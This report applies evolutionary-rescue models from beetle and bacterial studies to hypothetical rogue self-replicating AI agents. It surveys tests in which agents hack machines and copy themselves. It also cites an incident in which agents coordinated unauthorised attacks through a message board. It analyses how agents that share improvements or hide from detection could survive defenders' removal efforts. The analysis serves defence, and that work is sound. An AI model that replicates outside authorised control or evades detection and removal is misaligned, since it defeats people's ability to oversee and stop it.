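Microbial experiments involve huge populations, and many of the microbes reproduce asexually. Animals and plants with smaller populations usually adapt using the variation they already have. Red flour beetles are closer to this case, since they reproduce sexually and take five weeks per generation in the laboratory. Bell describes experiments in which Agashe and colleagues moved beetles from wheat to corn. Populations from a single strain died out, but those from a mixture of strains often recovered along a U-shaped curve.

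*Population demographic history and evolutionary rescue* (Olazcuaga, Lincke and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a past bottleneck, a temporary crash in numbers, makes beetles less able to cope with such a change. The experiment started from a diverse stock of about 10,000 beetles. Populations with a strong bottleneck had only two individuals in each of two consecutive generations, while those with an intermediate bottleneck had two in the first generation and six in the second. Both then had six generations on good food to grow. Diverse populations came straight from the stock.

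The expected loss of genetic variation follows from the numbers of parents. If H is the expected share of the stock's variation that remains and N the number of parents,

$$H_{t+1} = H_t\left(1 - \frac{1}{2N_t}\right).$$

Two parents pass on three quarters of the genetic variation. Two such generations therefore leave 56%, while a generation of two followed by one of six leaves 69%. After the six generations of regrowth, the populations had retained an average of 54% and 68% respectively, compared with 99% in the diverse populations.

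Each population then began with 100 beetles on a medium of 97% corn flour. The researchers counted every adult for six generations and treated a population as extinct if it had fewer than two beetles. They excluded populations with a parasite, which left 80 for analysis. The table gives the fitted average sizes of the surviving populations and the number of offspring per adult in a separate test at the end.

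| History | Populations | Died out | Average trough | Average in generation 6 | Offspring per adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse | 23 | 0 (0%) | 96 | 128 | 2.57 |
| Intermediate bottleneck | 23 | 5 (21.7%) | 65 | 87 | 1.70 |
| Strong bottleneck | 34 | 8 (23.5%) | 60 | 80 | 1.87 |

A past bottleneck clearly increased the risk of extinction, and surviving populations with more genetic variation grew faster at the end of the experiment. The experiment does not show whether bottlenecked populations fared worse because they lacked useful gene variants or because inbreeding had weakened them. It also could not distinguish well between strong and intermediate bottlenecks. Their estimated extinction probabilities differed by one percentage point, but the data are compatible with a difference of up to 14 points.

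The fitted curves have the same shape at different heights partly because Olazcuaga and colleagues' preferred model gives all three groups the same shape. They chose that model because they found no clear evidence that the shapes differed (p = 0.42), and it makes every group in the table recover by exactly a third from its trough. When they let the shapes vary, the diverse populations rose by 44% from their trough and the two bottlenecked groups by 20% and 32%. With only five generations of data in each curve, the analysis could easily miss real differences in shape.

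The early part of the curves also differs from the theory. Numbers first rose, because the founding beetles' parents had lived on good food, then fell after peaking in the second generation, where the curves in the table start. The diverse populations fell from this peak to about their starting size of 100, so their U reflects a drop from a temporary high more than a close escape from extinction. Adaptation probably contributed to the recovery, since Agashe's single-strain populations failed on corn, but counts alone do not show how much.

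### Luck in small populations

Several of the same researchers used computer simulations to examine how such recoveries depend on population size, genetic variation and crowding in *How density dependence, genetic erosion and the extinction vortex impact evolutionary rescue* (Nordstrom, Hufbauer and colleagues, 2023). The simulated individuals reproduced sexually and had 25 genes affecting one trait. A sudden change lowered average fitness to about 0.65. Populations started with 100 or 20 individuals and high or low genetic variation, and grew with or without crowding. There were no new mutations. Each of the eight combinations had 1,000 runs of up to 50 generations.

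In the table, a population counts as rescued if its members' expected number of offspring stays above one for three generations in a row. The last column gives the share of rescued populations that later died out.

| Starting size and variation | Rescued without crowding | Rescued with crowding | Increase in odds of extinction from crowding | Died out after rescue (without / with crowding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
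| 100, high | 92% | 71% | 5.0-fold | 4% / 12% |
| 100, low | 69% | 41% | 3.6-fold | 10% / 24% |
| 20, high | 44% | 36% | 1.5-fold | 21% / 27% |
| 20, low | 24% | 16% | 2.0-fold | 31% / 39% |

Starting size and variation have the same effects as in the experiments, but crowding reduces the advantage of a large population. With the settings used, crowding cuts each individual's expected offspring by 30% in a population of 100 and by only 7% in a population of 20. Large populations therefore fall much faster at first than they would without crowding, and their average size reaches a minimum about two thirds lower. Crowding eases as numbers fall, but by then the population may be small enough to go extinct by chance.

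Some small populations met the criterion for rescue immediately or after a single generation. Populations with 20 founders, high variation and no crowding produced 68 of these "instantaneous rescues", 16% of all rescues under those conditions. Populations of 100 never produced more than three in 1,000 runs. Selection had at most one generation to act, so it could hardly have caused these recoveries. In a population of 20, the founders may happen to carry unusually suitable genes, or the best-adapted few may happen to leave most of the offspring.

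Nordstrom and colleagues also tried a stricter criterion for rescue, under which a population had to exceed its starting size for three generations. Instantaneous rescues still made up 16% of successes in the same group, but later extinction became much rarer. Among small populations, 6 to 17% of those that met this criterion later died out, compared with 21 to 39% of those that met the fitness-based criterion. None of the large populations that met the stricter criterion died out during the simulation.

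These results suggest caution about short experiments with few individuals. At the end of the beetle experiment, the surviving bottlenecked populations averaged 80 to 87 members, still below their starting size, so the average population would not yet have met the stricter criterion. In the simulations with crowding, populations of 100 that regained their starting size took 20 to 28 generations on average, whereas the beetles had six. The beetles' growth rates are better evidence of adaptation than their numbers alone, because populations with more genetic variation had higher growth rates at the end, and luck would not produce that pattern.

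### The trough and the lost lineages

Bell considers the theory of evolutionary rescue one of the most successful in evolutionary biology because laboratory experiments have confirmed most of its predictions. But he calls these predictions mostly intuitive, and many models would predict that large and varied populations survive more often. In *Modeling evolutionary rescue*, Uecker, Osmond and colleagues likewise find theory and experiments broadly consistent, but close connections between particular models and particular experiments are still rare.

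The formulas for the trough allow a more demanding test because they predict specific numbers. For example, Orr and Unckless predict that changing r alone does not move t_min when a new mutation rescues the population. Testing this requires separate estimates of r and s and frequent counts around the minimum. Ramsayer and colleagues counted the cells in their second experiment at 0, 4, 23, 48 and 86 hours. Numbers fell until hour 48 and were higher at hour 86 in the surviving populations, so the trough could have come at any time between hours 23 and 86. That interval is too wide to test the formula for t_min, and the lowest count may be well above the true N_min.

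In the beetle experiment, which concerns adaptation through many genes of small effect, the trough came about 4.7 generations after the change. In Gomulkiewicz and Holt's model of that case, populations with less heritable variation should have deeper and later troughs. The bottlenecked beetles had deeper troughs, but Olazcuaga and colleagues did not detect a difference in timing. This is weak evidence against the predicted delay, because their experiment covered few generations.

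The prediction that most adapted lineages disappear within a few generations of arising is even harder to test. In the large bacterial cultures, Ramsayer and colleagues could detect resistant cells only when there were at least about 500, so they would have missed a lineage that died out with five or ten members. Their counts also combined resistant cells from all lineages. Sequencing the survivors, as Lindsey and colleagues did, identifies mutations that succeeded but not copies that were lost. An experimenter could mark individual lineages with short DNA tags and count the tags repeatedly during the decline, but a sample could still easily miss a lineage with only a few cells.

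Some indirect evidence suggests that the outcome is often settled before numbers recover. In the first bacterial experiment, the mixed populations that survived declined more slowly over the first 22 hours than those that died out. The large cultures in the second experiment showed the same difference between hours 23 and 48. Cultures that declined less in that period also tended to have a higher share of resistant cells at the end of it (correlation 0.46), so the adapted type was already slowing the fall in total numbers, as the model predicts. But the correlation accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between cultures, and the counts do not show when the populations that died out lost their last resistant cell.

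The beetle populations that died out lasted about five generations on average, close to the time when the surviving populations reached their trough. Their numbers usually fell sharply in the last generation before extinction instead of dwindling slowly. This agrees with Gomulkiewicz and Holt's view that, when adaptation involves many genes, the trough is the dangerous period. However, the experiment ended after six generations, and the average would probably have been higher if it had run long enough to record later extinctions.

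## Does the model fit self-replicating AI agents?

Orr and Unckless's model can apply to nonliving things. It requires individuals that leave successors resembling themselves, and a change after which most individuals no longer replace themselves. AI agents might one day meet these requirements. An AI agent is a large language model together with software, often called a harness, that lets it act on a computer. The language model's weights, a file of numbers, contain what it has learned, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can start another copy.

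A rogue AI population would consist of agents that run and make working copies of themselves outside anyone's authorised control. This version of the scenario comes from a 2024 threat model of "rogue replication" by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Its researchers had already studied what they called autonomous replication and adaptation in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato, Du and colleagues, 2023), for which they built four simple agents from the models GPT-4 and Claude.

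### What tests had shown by late 2026

Early tests covered self-replication one part at a time. *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2025) divided it into obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out of its developer's control, starting copies on new computers and keeping them running. The five leading models tested succeeded at many of the component tasks but posed no credible threat of self-replication. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reported that models with as few as 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) completed the whole process in some of the ten trials each was given.

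AI models' success rates on self-replication tests by the UK's AISI rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. In December 2025 the institute still thought models would probably fail in real conditions, partly because they had trouble gaining and keeping access to new computers. It had no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate.

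In May 2026, Air, Volkov and colleagues at the safety group Palisade Research combined the steps in one test, described in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They told agents to break into another computer on a test network and start a working copy of themselves there. Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion parameters and runs on a single high-end graphics processor, copied itself in 33% of attempts. A larger Qwen model succeeded in 6 to 19%.

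Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33%, but both were installing Qwen rather than copying themselves. *Autoreplicarea inteligenței artificiale nu mai e SF*, Antena 3's Romanian account of a Euronews report, explains that the researchers used Qwen because the two models' own weights are not public. The new agents therefore had Qwen's abilities, and the 81% applies only to the first step. Antena 3 also describes a chain of copies making further copies, in which Qwen3.6-27B spread across four computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers stopped it after three steps, while the last copy was still working.

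The researchers had planted weaknesses in the target machines, which made this easier than it would be elsewhere. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared such environments to "soft jelly" and expected the models to do worse on a company network with even moderate monitoring. He also thought that their size would make them easy to detect, since each new copy could mean sending 100 gigabytes through the network. Experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* raise the same objection.

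Size is less of an obstacle for small models on household devices, which are often poorly secured. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published tests of this kind of self-replication on 12 October 2026. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could carry out the individual steps but struggled to complete the sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it, but Anthropic had simplified the tests by removing some security steps. Anthropic predicted that if small models kept improving at their past rate, they would replicate autonomously, though probably slowly, by the end of 2026.

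The Indian Express' *AI could 'self-replicate' and hijack internet, warns Anthropic* reports that another of these tests ran a small Google model across 15 cheap Android TV boxes. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Michael Bailey, who studies networks of hijacked devices at Georgia Tech, said he expects self-replicating models to appear eventually. But he objected that Anthropic had used an emulated network that was trivial to break into, and that "self-replicating" was the wrong word for a setup that split a model across devices. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) adds the objection that the model in control ran elsewhere.

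Nobody appears to have documented a self-sustaining rogue AI population. O'Reilly knew of no language model that had copied itself this way outside a test. In October, Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, presented their theory of runaway growth as a prediction about something nobody had yet observed. They cite a real incident in which agents inside OpenAI's systems set up a message board, shared discoveries and coordinated unauthorised attacks on outside systems. They treat it as agents recruiting others that were already running, which is one way a population can grow, but they do not claim the group could sustain itself.

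### Translating the symbols

Crawley and Tanaka also define the terms needed to apply the population model to AI agents. They count as an individual any running AI system, with its tools, memory and budget, that can help add others. A copied file does not count until it is running, and a controller with several helpers counts as one individual if they act as one system. By this definition, the AI model spread over 15 TV boxes was at most one individual.

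The counterpart of a generation is the average duration of an attempt to add agents, τ. During that time, a single agent succeeds with probability q, and each success adds κ agents on average. Meanwhile the population loses a fraction μ of its members, because their budgets run out, their access expires or someone shuts them down. If the agents work independently, the population changes according to

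$$\tau\frac{dN}{dt} = N(\kappa q - \mu).$$

The population of agents grows only if q is greater than μ/κ. Doubling the number of agents doubles both gains and losses, so the population's size doesn't affect whether it grows.

An agent therefore leaves 1 + κq − μ successors per interval on average, counting itself if it is still running. This is its absolute fitness. If losses exceed gains, the original type declines at

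$$r = \mu - \kappa q,$$

and an adapted type that differs only in its higher chance of success, q′, has an advantage of about

$$s = \kappa(q' - q).$$

For example, suppose each success adds one agent and 5% of agents disappear per interval. If the original type succeeds 4% of the time and the adapted type succeeds 6% of the time, the rates match those in the running example, r = 0.01 and s = 0.02.

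| Quantity | Counterpart among AI agents | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | A running system that can help to add others | Copies made by Air and colleagues' agents went on to make copies |
| Generation | Average duration of an attempt, including failures | One chain of three successes, at about 54 minutes each |
| N0 | Agents running when conditions change | Nothing, for lack of a known rogue population |
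| r | Losses minus gains, μ − κq | q on test networks, but not μ |
| s | κ(q′ − q), or a similar gain from lower losses | Differences in q between models on test networks |
| u | Chance per agent and interval of a new heritable improvement | Mutations in tiny language models only |

Without a value for μ, the success rates do not show whether a population of such agents would grow or decline. If an agent succeeds in 33% of attempts and each success adds one copy, the population grows if it loses fewer than 33% of its members in the time each agent makes one attempt, and shrinks if it loses more. In Air and colleagues' experiment, nobody was trying to find and remove the copies. Outside a test network, q would presumably be lower and μ higher.

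The generation time is also uncertain. At 54 minutes per generation, the running example would reach its trough after about 11 days. But that figure comes from three successes in a row on prepared machines, so it is a poor estimate of an average that should include failed attempts.

### A threshold created by collaboration

Crawley and Tanaka's main result concerns agents that work together. In this version, the whole population makes one shared attempt per interval, which succeeds with probability p(N). A success adds κ agents for each one already running, so

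$$\tau\frac{dN}{dt} = N\left[\kappa\,p(N) - \mu\right].$$

If larger groups succeed more often, there can be a critical population size at which gains equal losses. Populations below that size decline and populations above it grow, even if the individual agents are equally capable. This is a strong Allee effect, like the one in Goldberg and Friedman's model of bacteria.

To derive p(N), they treat each attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Each further level of the tree multiplies the work by a constant factor, and each small increase in depth solves the same fraction of the cases that remain unsolved. If the agents divide the work without duplicating it, the chance of failure falls as a power of population size:

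$$p(N) = 1 - (1 - p_{\text{ref}})\left(\frac{N}{N_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{-\beta}$$

Here p_ref is the success rate of a group of N_ref agents, and β measures how much collaboration helps. Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ gives the critical size:

$$N_{\text{crit}} = N_{\text{ref}}\left(\frac{1 - p_{\text{ref}}}{1 - \mu/\kappa}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

In their example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds a success rate of 10%, while growth requires 20%. With β = 0.035, doubling the group reduces the chance of failure by only 2.4%. The 16 agents could not sustain themselves, but a group of more than about 463 would grow.

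The critical size is very sensitive to β. Crawley and Tanaka fitted β to OpenAI's published results for 1, 4 and 16 agents on a security test and got values between 0.025 and 0.069. With the example's other values unchanged, the critical size would be about 1,800 at β = 0.025 and about 90 at β = 0.069. Crawley and Tanaka treat the fits as a consistency check because each uses only three points and the test does not involve replication.

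The results also depend on how the agents collaborate. In one variant, some of the agents' work overlaps, and the critical size rises to about 1,700. In another, coordination becomes a burden in large groups, and the population grows only when it has between about 760 and 2,600 agents, so a growing population would level off at the upper limit.

The basic version also assumes that agents never run short of computers or access, and that the fraction of agents lost stays the same at any population size. A large population could easily violate both assumptions by using up the easiest targets and attracting attention. Crawley and Tanaka call their work a toy theory and offer it as a framework for discussion and experiments. They do not claim that any existing group of agents is near a threshold.

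The equation tracks average population size, which understates the danger to the agents if they all depend on one shared attempt. They then succeed or fail together, much as organisms share good and bad years, and a larger population does not reduce this variation. Suppose the population loses 10% of its members per interval and gains 50% after a success. At a success rate of 20%, its average size holds steady, but a typical population shrinks because one interval of 40% net growth does not make up for four with a 10% loss. A typical population needs a success rate of about 24% to hold steady, which raises the critical size in the example from 463 to about 1,900. Crawley and Tanaka do not make this calculation, but it follows from their assumptions if each shared attempt either succeeds completely or fails.

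Their model describes decline and growth but not rescue, because it has no heritable variation. The mix of agent types stays fixed as numbers change, so no type can spread at the expense of another. In the example, a population of 300 would keep declining. If all 300 agents acquired an improvement that raised the success rate of a 16-agent group from 10% to 12%, the critical size would fall to about 244 and the population would start to grow. But the improvement would first have to arise and spread through the population.

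### Do AI agents evolve?

Researchers disagree about how far Darwinian evolution applies to AI. Müller, Szathmáry and colleagues treat evolvable AI as a serious prospect in a 2026 PNAS paper, while the philosophers Boudry and Friederich hold that evolution is less Darwinian when agents with foresight steer it. The disagreement is about where variation comes from. Mutations in organisms arise whether or not they would be useful, and selection then favours the few that help. An agent with foresight could instead identify a problem and make a change to fix it.

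In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) tested whether language models can evolve in the Darwinian sense. Copying a weight file exactly produces no variation for selection to act on, so Hintze built tiny models that reproduce with errors. Each model wrote out a text that served as both the program for building its offspring and the offspring's training data. Errors in the text acted as mutations, and models passed on those that did not stop them from reproducing.

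In one experiment, 100 of these models competed for a fixed amount of computing. Only 5.5% of the ancestor's offspring were exact copies, and in generations 1 to 3, only 7 to 12 of the 100 models could reproduce. Two mutations that improved copying then spread. By the last of the 16 generations, 88 models could reproduce, and 92% of their offspring were exact copies.

The number of working models fell and then recovered, but this was not clearly evolutionary rescue. Conditions had not suddenly worsened, apart from a computer failure that left 39 of the first 100 models without offspring. The population might also have survived without adapting, because an ancestor that produced 24 offspring left slightly more than one exact copy of itself on average.

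Another of Hintze's populations died out because selection favoured fast parents. In generation 17, a mutant that hardly trained its offspring took 99 of the 100 parent places. Those offspring could not reproduce, and the population ended in the next generation. The mutant's absolute fitness was zero despite its large relative advantage.

Selection can also reduce u to zero. In a further experiment, the models copied their weights with random changes, at four different mutation rates and with 100 populations at each. Most populations at the highest rate died out as harmful mutations accumulated, but in 12, a mutation that switched off further mutation took over, and the models then copied themselves exactly. This protected them from harmful mutations, but it also meant they would have no new variants if conditions changed.

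These models had at most 1.2 million parameters. Hintze also let a language model with 600 million parameters, still small by current standards, train a successor on its own output. This took two to three days on one processor, and on standard tests the successor beat chance by only about a third as much as its parent did. Breeding a population of good copies this way is currently infeasible. A capable model could instead copy its weights and then train the copy further. Hintze did not test this and calls it Lamarckian rather than Darwinian, because the copy would inherit what its parent had acquired.

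However, agents pass on more than their weights. In Air and colleagues' experiment, each new agent also received the harness and the prompt. If an agent improved its instructions or tools and passed them on, its successors would differ heritably from other agents with identical weights. So u could be above zero even if the weights are copied exactly.

The definition of evolutionary rescue requires heritable adaptation but not blind mutation. A population that survived by deliberately changing itself would therefore qualify if the change passed to its successors, whether or not the process counts as Darwinian. But the formulas for the chance of rescue and for the trough assume that improvements arise rarely and by chance in single individuals.

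### Shared improvements and identical copies

The running example's chance of rescue is 18%, even though ten adapted copies are expected, because each copy has to found a lineage alone. An agent that discovers an improvement might instead send it to the whole population. One discovery would then be enough for rescue, and if ten are expected, the chance of at least one is over 99.99%.

The trajectory would also change. If the discovery came at generation 100 and all 3,679 remaining agents adopted it immediately, the population would start growing by 1% per generation and return to 10,000 by generation 200. The trajectory would be V-shaped, with a low point of 3,679 agents, compared with 1,000 individuals at generation 300 in the original example. This is an extreme case, because some agents might be out of contact or unable to use the improvement. But the message board in the OpenAI incident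 is evidence that agents can share discoveries when they have a channel.

Deliberate search would also make the rate of new improvements depend less on population size. A few capable agents with ample computing power could keep searching at the same rate while the rest disappeared. At the running example's initial rate of one improvement every ten generations, they would find about 57 by generation 570, when half of the unrescued populations have died out. Conversely, ten thousand identical agents might all try the same useless changes and so explore little more than one agent could.

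Identical copies provide no standing variation. A measure that stops one copy will stop every other copy in the same situation, so the population could collapse almost at once instead of declining by 1% per generation. The rescue formula treats lineages as independent, which is a poor assumption for agents with the same weaknesses.

A mixed population would be harder to eliminate. The Indian Express quotes Anthropic's view that a swarm of different models, running on different hardware and replicating in different ways, may be a more realistic worst case. Some members might already be able to grow in conditions that stop the others. In the running example, 150 such agents among 10,000 would give a 95% chance of rescue. Standing variation could therefore range from none to enough to make rescue likely, depending on how the population began.

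### Dormant copies and new arrivals

Extinction is also less final for software than the model assumes. Crawley and Tanaka count only running systems, so a population can have no members while copies of its weights remain on a disk, and one of these copies could start running again much later. Seeds and spores give some organisms a similar reserve, but the basic rescue model has no dormant stage, and a population that reaches zero stays there.

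A dormant copy produces no successors or new variants, so it does not help a population adapt. If it restarts after conditions have improved, the population recovers without evolutionary rescue. But a dormant copy could contribute to rescue if its type had disappeared among the running agents and could grow in the new conditions.

New agents may also arrive from outside, like the immigrants in demographic rescue. People can download and run models with published weights, and existing agents can recruit others. If one agent arrives each generation and the population otherwise declines by 1% per generation, it settles at about 100 agents instead of falling to zero. At the mutation rate in the running example, those 100 agents would produce an establishing lineage only about once every 50,000 generations.

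Adapted agents could arrive much sooner, because developers keep training better models. If one arrival in a hundred could grow in the new conditions, and each of these had a 2% chance of establishing, the first success would take about 5,000 generations on average. The chance of rescue would approach 100% if such agents kept arriving, whereas a closed population has only a limited number of chances before it dies out. The rogue population would then only have to acquire adaptations produced by the developers' training.

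## When would pressure on a rogue AI population matter most?

Suppose a rogue AI population behaved like the running example, with 10,000 agents that decline by 1% per generation and an 18% chance that a new adapted type rescues them. People trying to eliminate the agents can add pressure by removing agents or lowering the rate at which they make successors. The rescue model predicts how the effect of a given amount of pressure depends on when people apply it.

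No published work appears to make this prediction for AI. Crawley and Tanaka recommend "population pacing", in which developers increase the number of deployed agents in steps and estimate at each step how close the group is to runaway growth. That advice applies to agents still under their developers' control and does not cover when to remove agents that have escaped it. The percentages given here for AI agents were calculated for this report from Orr and Unckless's model. They apply only if rogue agents adapt as the model assumes, through rare improvements that arise in single agents and pass only to those agents' successors.

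### One blow, early or late

If a single blow at the start removes 95% of all agents, adapted or not, 500 agents remain. On average, they produce 0.5 adapted copies instead of ten before they die out, so the chance of rescue falls from 18% to 1%. The defenders have to remove 9,500 agents to achieve this.

At generation 300, the average population that will recover is at its trough of 1,000 agents. The blow removes 950 of them, leaving 25 adapted agents and 25 of the original type. Each adapted agent has a 2% chance of founding a lasting line, so at least one of the 25 succeeds about 40% of the time. Only 18% of populations would have recovered without the blow, so the overall chance of rescue is about 7%. Allowing for the wide variation in the number of adapted agents lowers this to about 6%.

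The late blow requires a tenth as many removals as the early one but leaves a chance of rescue about six times as high. Removing only 950 agents at the start would be far less effective than either blow, because 9,050 would remain and the chance of rescue would still be almost 17%.

The table shows how the effect of removing 95% of the agents depends on the generation in which it happens, accounting for variation between populations. For comparison, the last column gives the chance of rescue if the defenders remove the same number of agents at the start.

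| Generation of the blow | Agents in a recovering population | Agents removed | Chance of rescue | Same number removed at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 9,500 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 3,747 | 3,560 | 1.5% | 12% |
| 200 | 1,538 | 1,461 | 3.1% | 16% |
| 300 | 1,000 | 950 | 6.2% | 17% |
| 400 | 1,548 | 1,471 | 10% | 16% |
| 500 | 3,778 | 3,589 | 13% | 12% |

The chance of rescue rises steadily with delay, both before and after the population's trough, because the adapted lineages have had longer to grow. The number of removals needed is lowest at the trough. A blow at generation 200 takes about 50% more removals than one at generation 300 but leaves half the chance of rescue, so defenders who can manage the extra removals might prefer the earlier blow. After the trough, delay increases both the number of removals needed and the chance of rescue.

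Waiting has another drawback if the agents do harm while they run. The original type runs for a million agent-generations in total, 95% of them before generation 300. A blow at the start prevents most of that activity, but by the trough nearly all of it has already happened.

The case for acting early is even stronger if agents share their improvements. At the rates in the running example, the first improvement arises after about ten generations. If every agent adopted it, the population would start growing again almost at once, from about 9,000 members, and would never spend long at low numbers. Removing 95% of the agents at the start would reduce the expected number of improvements from ten to 0.5, and the chance of rescue to a little over a third.

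### What removal costs

Pressure is better applied early if the effort needed to remove agents depends on the fraction removed, and at the trough if it depends on the number removed.

Some measures take about the same effort however many agents they stop. If all the agents run on stolen accounts at one cloud provider, for example, the provider can cancel the accounts together. If they all entered through the same software flaw, one patch may close it. Waiting for the population to fall before using such a measure saves no effort. Other work has to be done agent by agent, as when technicians inspect and clean each hijacked computer. If the technicians already know where the agents are, cleaning 950 computers takes about a tenth as much work as cleaning 9,500.

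The defenders would usually have to find the agents first. Suppose the agents are scattered at random over a million computers that the defenders can search. At the start, one computer in 100 hosts an agent, and at the trough one in 1,000 does. To find 95% of the agents, the defenders have to check about 950,000 computers in either case. Each agent found at the trough therefore takes ten times as much searching, which cancels the advantage of having fewer agents to find.

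Waiting still saves a little, because cleaning an infected computer also costs something and fewer are infected at the trough. In this example, however, cleaning a computer would have to cost 125 times as much as checking one for a blow at the trough to cost half as much as one at the start. That ratio is plausible if a program checks computers automatically and people clean them by hand, but less plausible if the agents are hard to recognise.

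Rogue AIs are also likely to get harder to find as their numbers fall. Crawley and Tanaka suggest extending their model so that larger populations lose a larger fraction of their members because defenders detect them more easily. A population at its trough would then lose a smaller fraction per generation than it did at the start, and defenders would have to work harder to maintain the same rate of loss.

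Agents also differ in how well they hide. A search finds the conspicuous ones first, so the surviving 5% are not a random sample. If adapted agents owe their advantage to being hard to find, a blow that removes 95% of the original type might remove only half of the adapted ones. At generation 300, about 250 adapted agents would then survive on average, and the chance of rescue would be 15%, hardly lower than without the blow. The same blow at the start would still cut the chance of rescue to 1%, because the running example begins with no adapted agents. Acting early would have less of an advantage if some well-hidden agents were present from the beginning.

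For these reasons, when the defenders have to search for the agents, the effort required probably depends more on the fraction they deal with than on the number. The calculation favours waiting mainly when they already know where the agents are but can deal with only a limited number.

### Which agents the pressure reaches

Defenders can also apply pressure continuously, by raising the rate at which agents disappear or making it harder for them to produce successors. The effect depends mainly on whether this pressure acts on the adapted type.

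Take the earlier example in which 5% of agents disappear per generation, while 4% of the original type and 6% of the adapted type succeed in adding one agent. The defenders have two ways of doubling the decline of the original type to 2%:

| Measure | Original type | Adapted type | Chance of rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Declines by 1% | Grows by 1% | 18% |
| Block a method of copying that only the original type uses, so that 3% of its agents succeed | Declines by 2% | Grows by 1% | 9.5% |
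| Find and remove a further 1% of all agents per generation | Declines by 2% | Stays level on average | 0% |

The first measure halves the number of adapted copies that arise but doesn't change each copy's chance of establishing. The second stops the adapted type from growing, so every lineage eventually dies out by chance, provided that the defenders keep the measure in place indefinitely. Selectivity matters more here than timing. A selective measure applied from the first generation leaves a 9.5% chance of rescue, while a single unselective blow 300 generations later leaves about 6%.

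At the trough, pressure on the original type alone barely reduces the chance of rescue. The 500 remaining agents of that type will produce only 0.5 more adapted copies on average, so removing all of them lowers the chance from 18% to 17%. If the defenders instead removed 95% of the adapted agents (475) and no others, the chance would be 7%.

Removing the original type may help the adapted one if the two compete, an effect that biologists such as Marrec and Bitbol call competitive release. At the trough, this benefit could easily outweigh the loss of new mutants, because hardly any useful ones are still to come. For example, suppose competition for a limited supply of vulnerable computers halves the adapted type's growth rate, from 1% to 0.5%, when there are 1,000 agents in all. If crowding slows growth in proportion to total numbers, removing the 500 agents of the original type would raise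 the rate to 0.75%.

Defenders may find it easiest to target the original type because they know it. A detection rule written for known agents will miss any that behave differently, as the adapted type might. A falling count of known agents would then look like success while an unrecognised type was growing.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) considers a related problem in which humans control the replication of AI systems. It uses an evolutionary model to examine whether penalising misaligned systems favours real alignment or another response to human demands, such as appearing aligned to evaluators or replicating through channels that humans do not control. In the simplest case, natural selection favours the type with the highest growth factor, so a penalty that misses a type that evades control can help that type spread.

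### Second strikes in cancer treatment

Cancer researchers have studied a similar timing problem. A first drug often shrinks a tumour until resistant cells make it grow again, and doctors normally start a second drug only when they see this relapse. Under "two-strike" therapy, they would switch drugs earlier, while the tumour is small.

In *Preventing evolutionary rescue in cancer using two-strike therapy*, Patil, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used rescue theory and simulations to find the best time to switch from the first drug to the second. Their standard tumour has a million cells sensitive to both drugs, 100 resistant to the first drug and 100 resistant to the second. Eradication was most likely if the switch came when the tumour was near its minimum size, and probably too small for doctors to detect. Switching somewhat too late was usually better than switching too early. The method failed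 in large tumours, and the chance of eradication never exceeded 40% when the tumour started with more than 100 million cells.

The second drug works at the trough because it kills the cells that survived the first. Cells resistant only to the second drug are the main danger. They die out gradually during the first treatment, but if doctors switch too early, some remain and can grow once the first drug stops. Dabi, Brown and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Evolutionary rescue model informs strategies for driving cancer cell populations to extinction*. When the switch came at the best time, 99% of tumours without cells resistant only to the second drug died out, compared with at most 6% of those that had any.

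This reason for waiting doesn't apply if both treatments can continue together. Patients may not tolerate two drugs at once, but people removing rogue agents could often add a new measure while keeping the old one. Dabi and colleagues found that giving both drugs from the start generally worked better than even a well-timed sequence, as long as no single mutation gave strong resistance to both.

The same is true of the running example. Suppose an agent needs two separate adaptations to grow under two measures, each adaptation arises with a chance of 1 in 100,000 per agent per generation, and agents without both decline by 1%. The chance of rescue is about 0.04% if both measures are in force from the start, 0.15% if the defenders add the second at generation 200, 0.4% if they add it at generation 300, and about 1% if they add it at generation 400. Even at the trough, a lasting measure that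 the adapted type cannot withstand does far more than a single 95% cut, and it works better the earlier it starts.

The weak point is resistance to both measures at once, which cancer researchers call cross-resistance. A more capable AI model might get around several defences that have little in common. If one improvement could defeat both measures, and arose as often as before, the chance of rescue would return to 18% no matter when the second measure began.

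### A threshold at low numbers

Without an Allee effect, a small adapted population can grow as fast per head as a large one. The 25 adapted agents that survive a late blow still have a 40% chance of recovery between them. The best reason to keep up the pressure when numbers are low is that agents may have to work together to replace their losses. If they do, a small enough group will decline even if every member is adapted.

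In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a collaborating group grows only if it has more than about 463 agents. Suppose such a group loses 10% of its members per interval and adds 50% when its shared attempt succeeds. The formula then gives these average growth rates:

| Agents in the group | Average change per interval |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | +1.1% |
| 400 | −0.2% |
| 200 | −1.2% |
| 50 | −3.2% |

Removing 540 agents from a group of 1,000 would turn growth into decline. The same removal at the start of the running example would lower the average trough only from 1,000 to 973. Removing a fixed number of agents therefore has a much larger effect at the trough, if the population is close to a threshold at that point.

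Stopping just below the threshold would still be unwise. A group of 400 declines so slowly that it would take hundreds of intervals to halve at its initial rate, and a little luck could bring it back above 463. Removing 95% of the group of 1,000 would leave 50 agents, and a group of that size declines about 16 times as fast as a group of 400.

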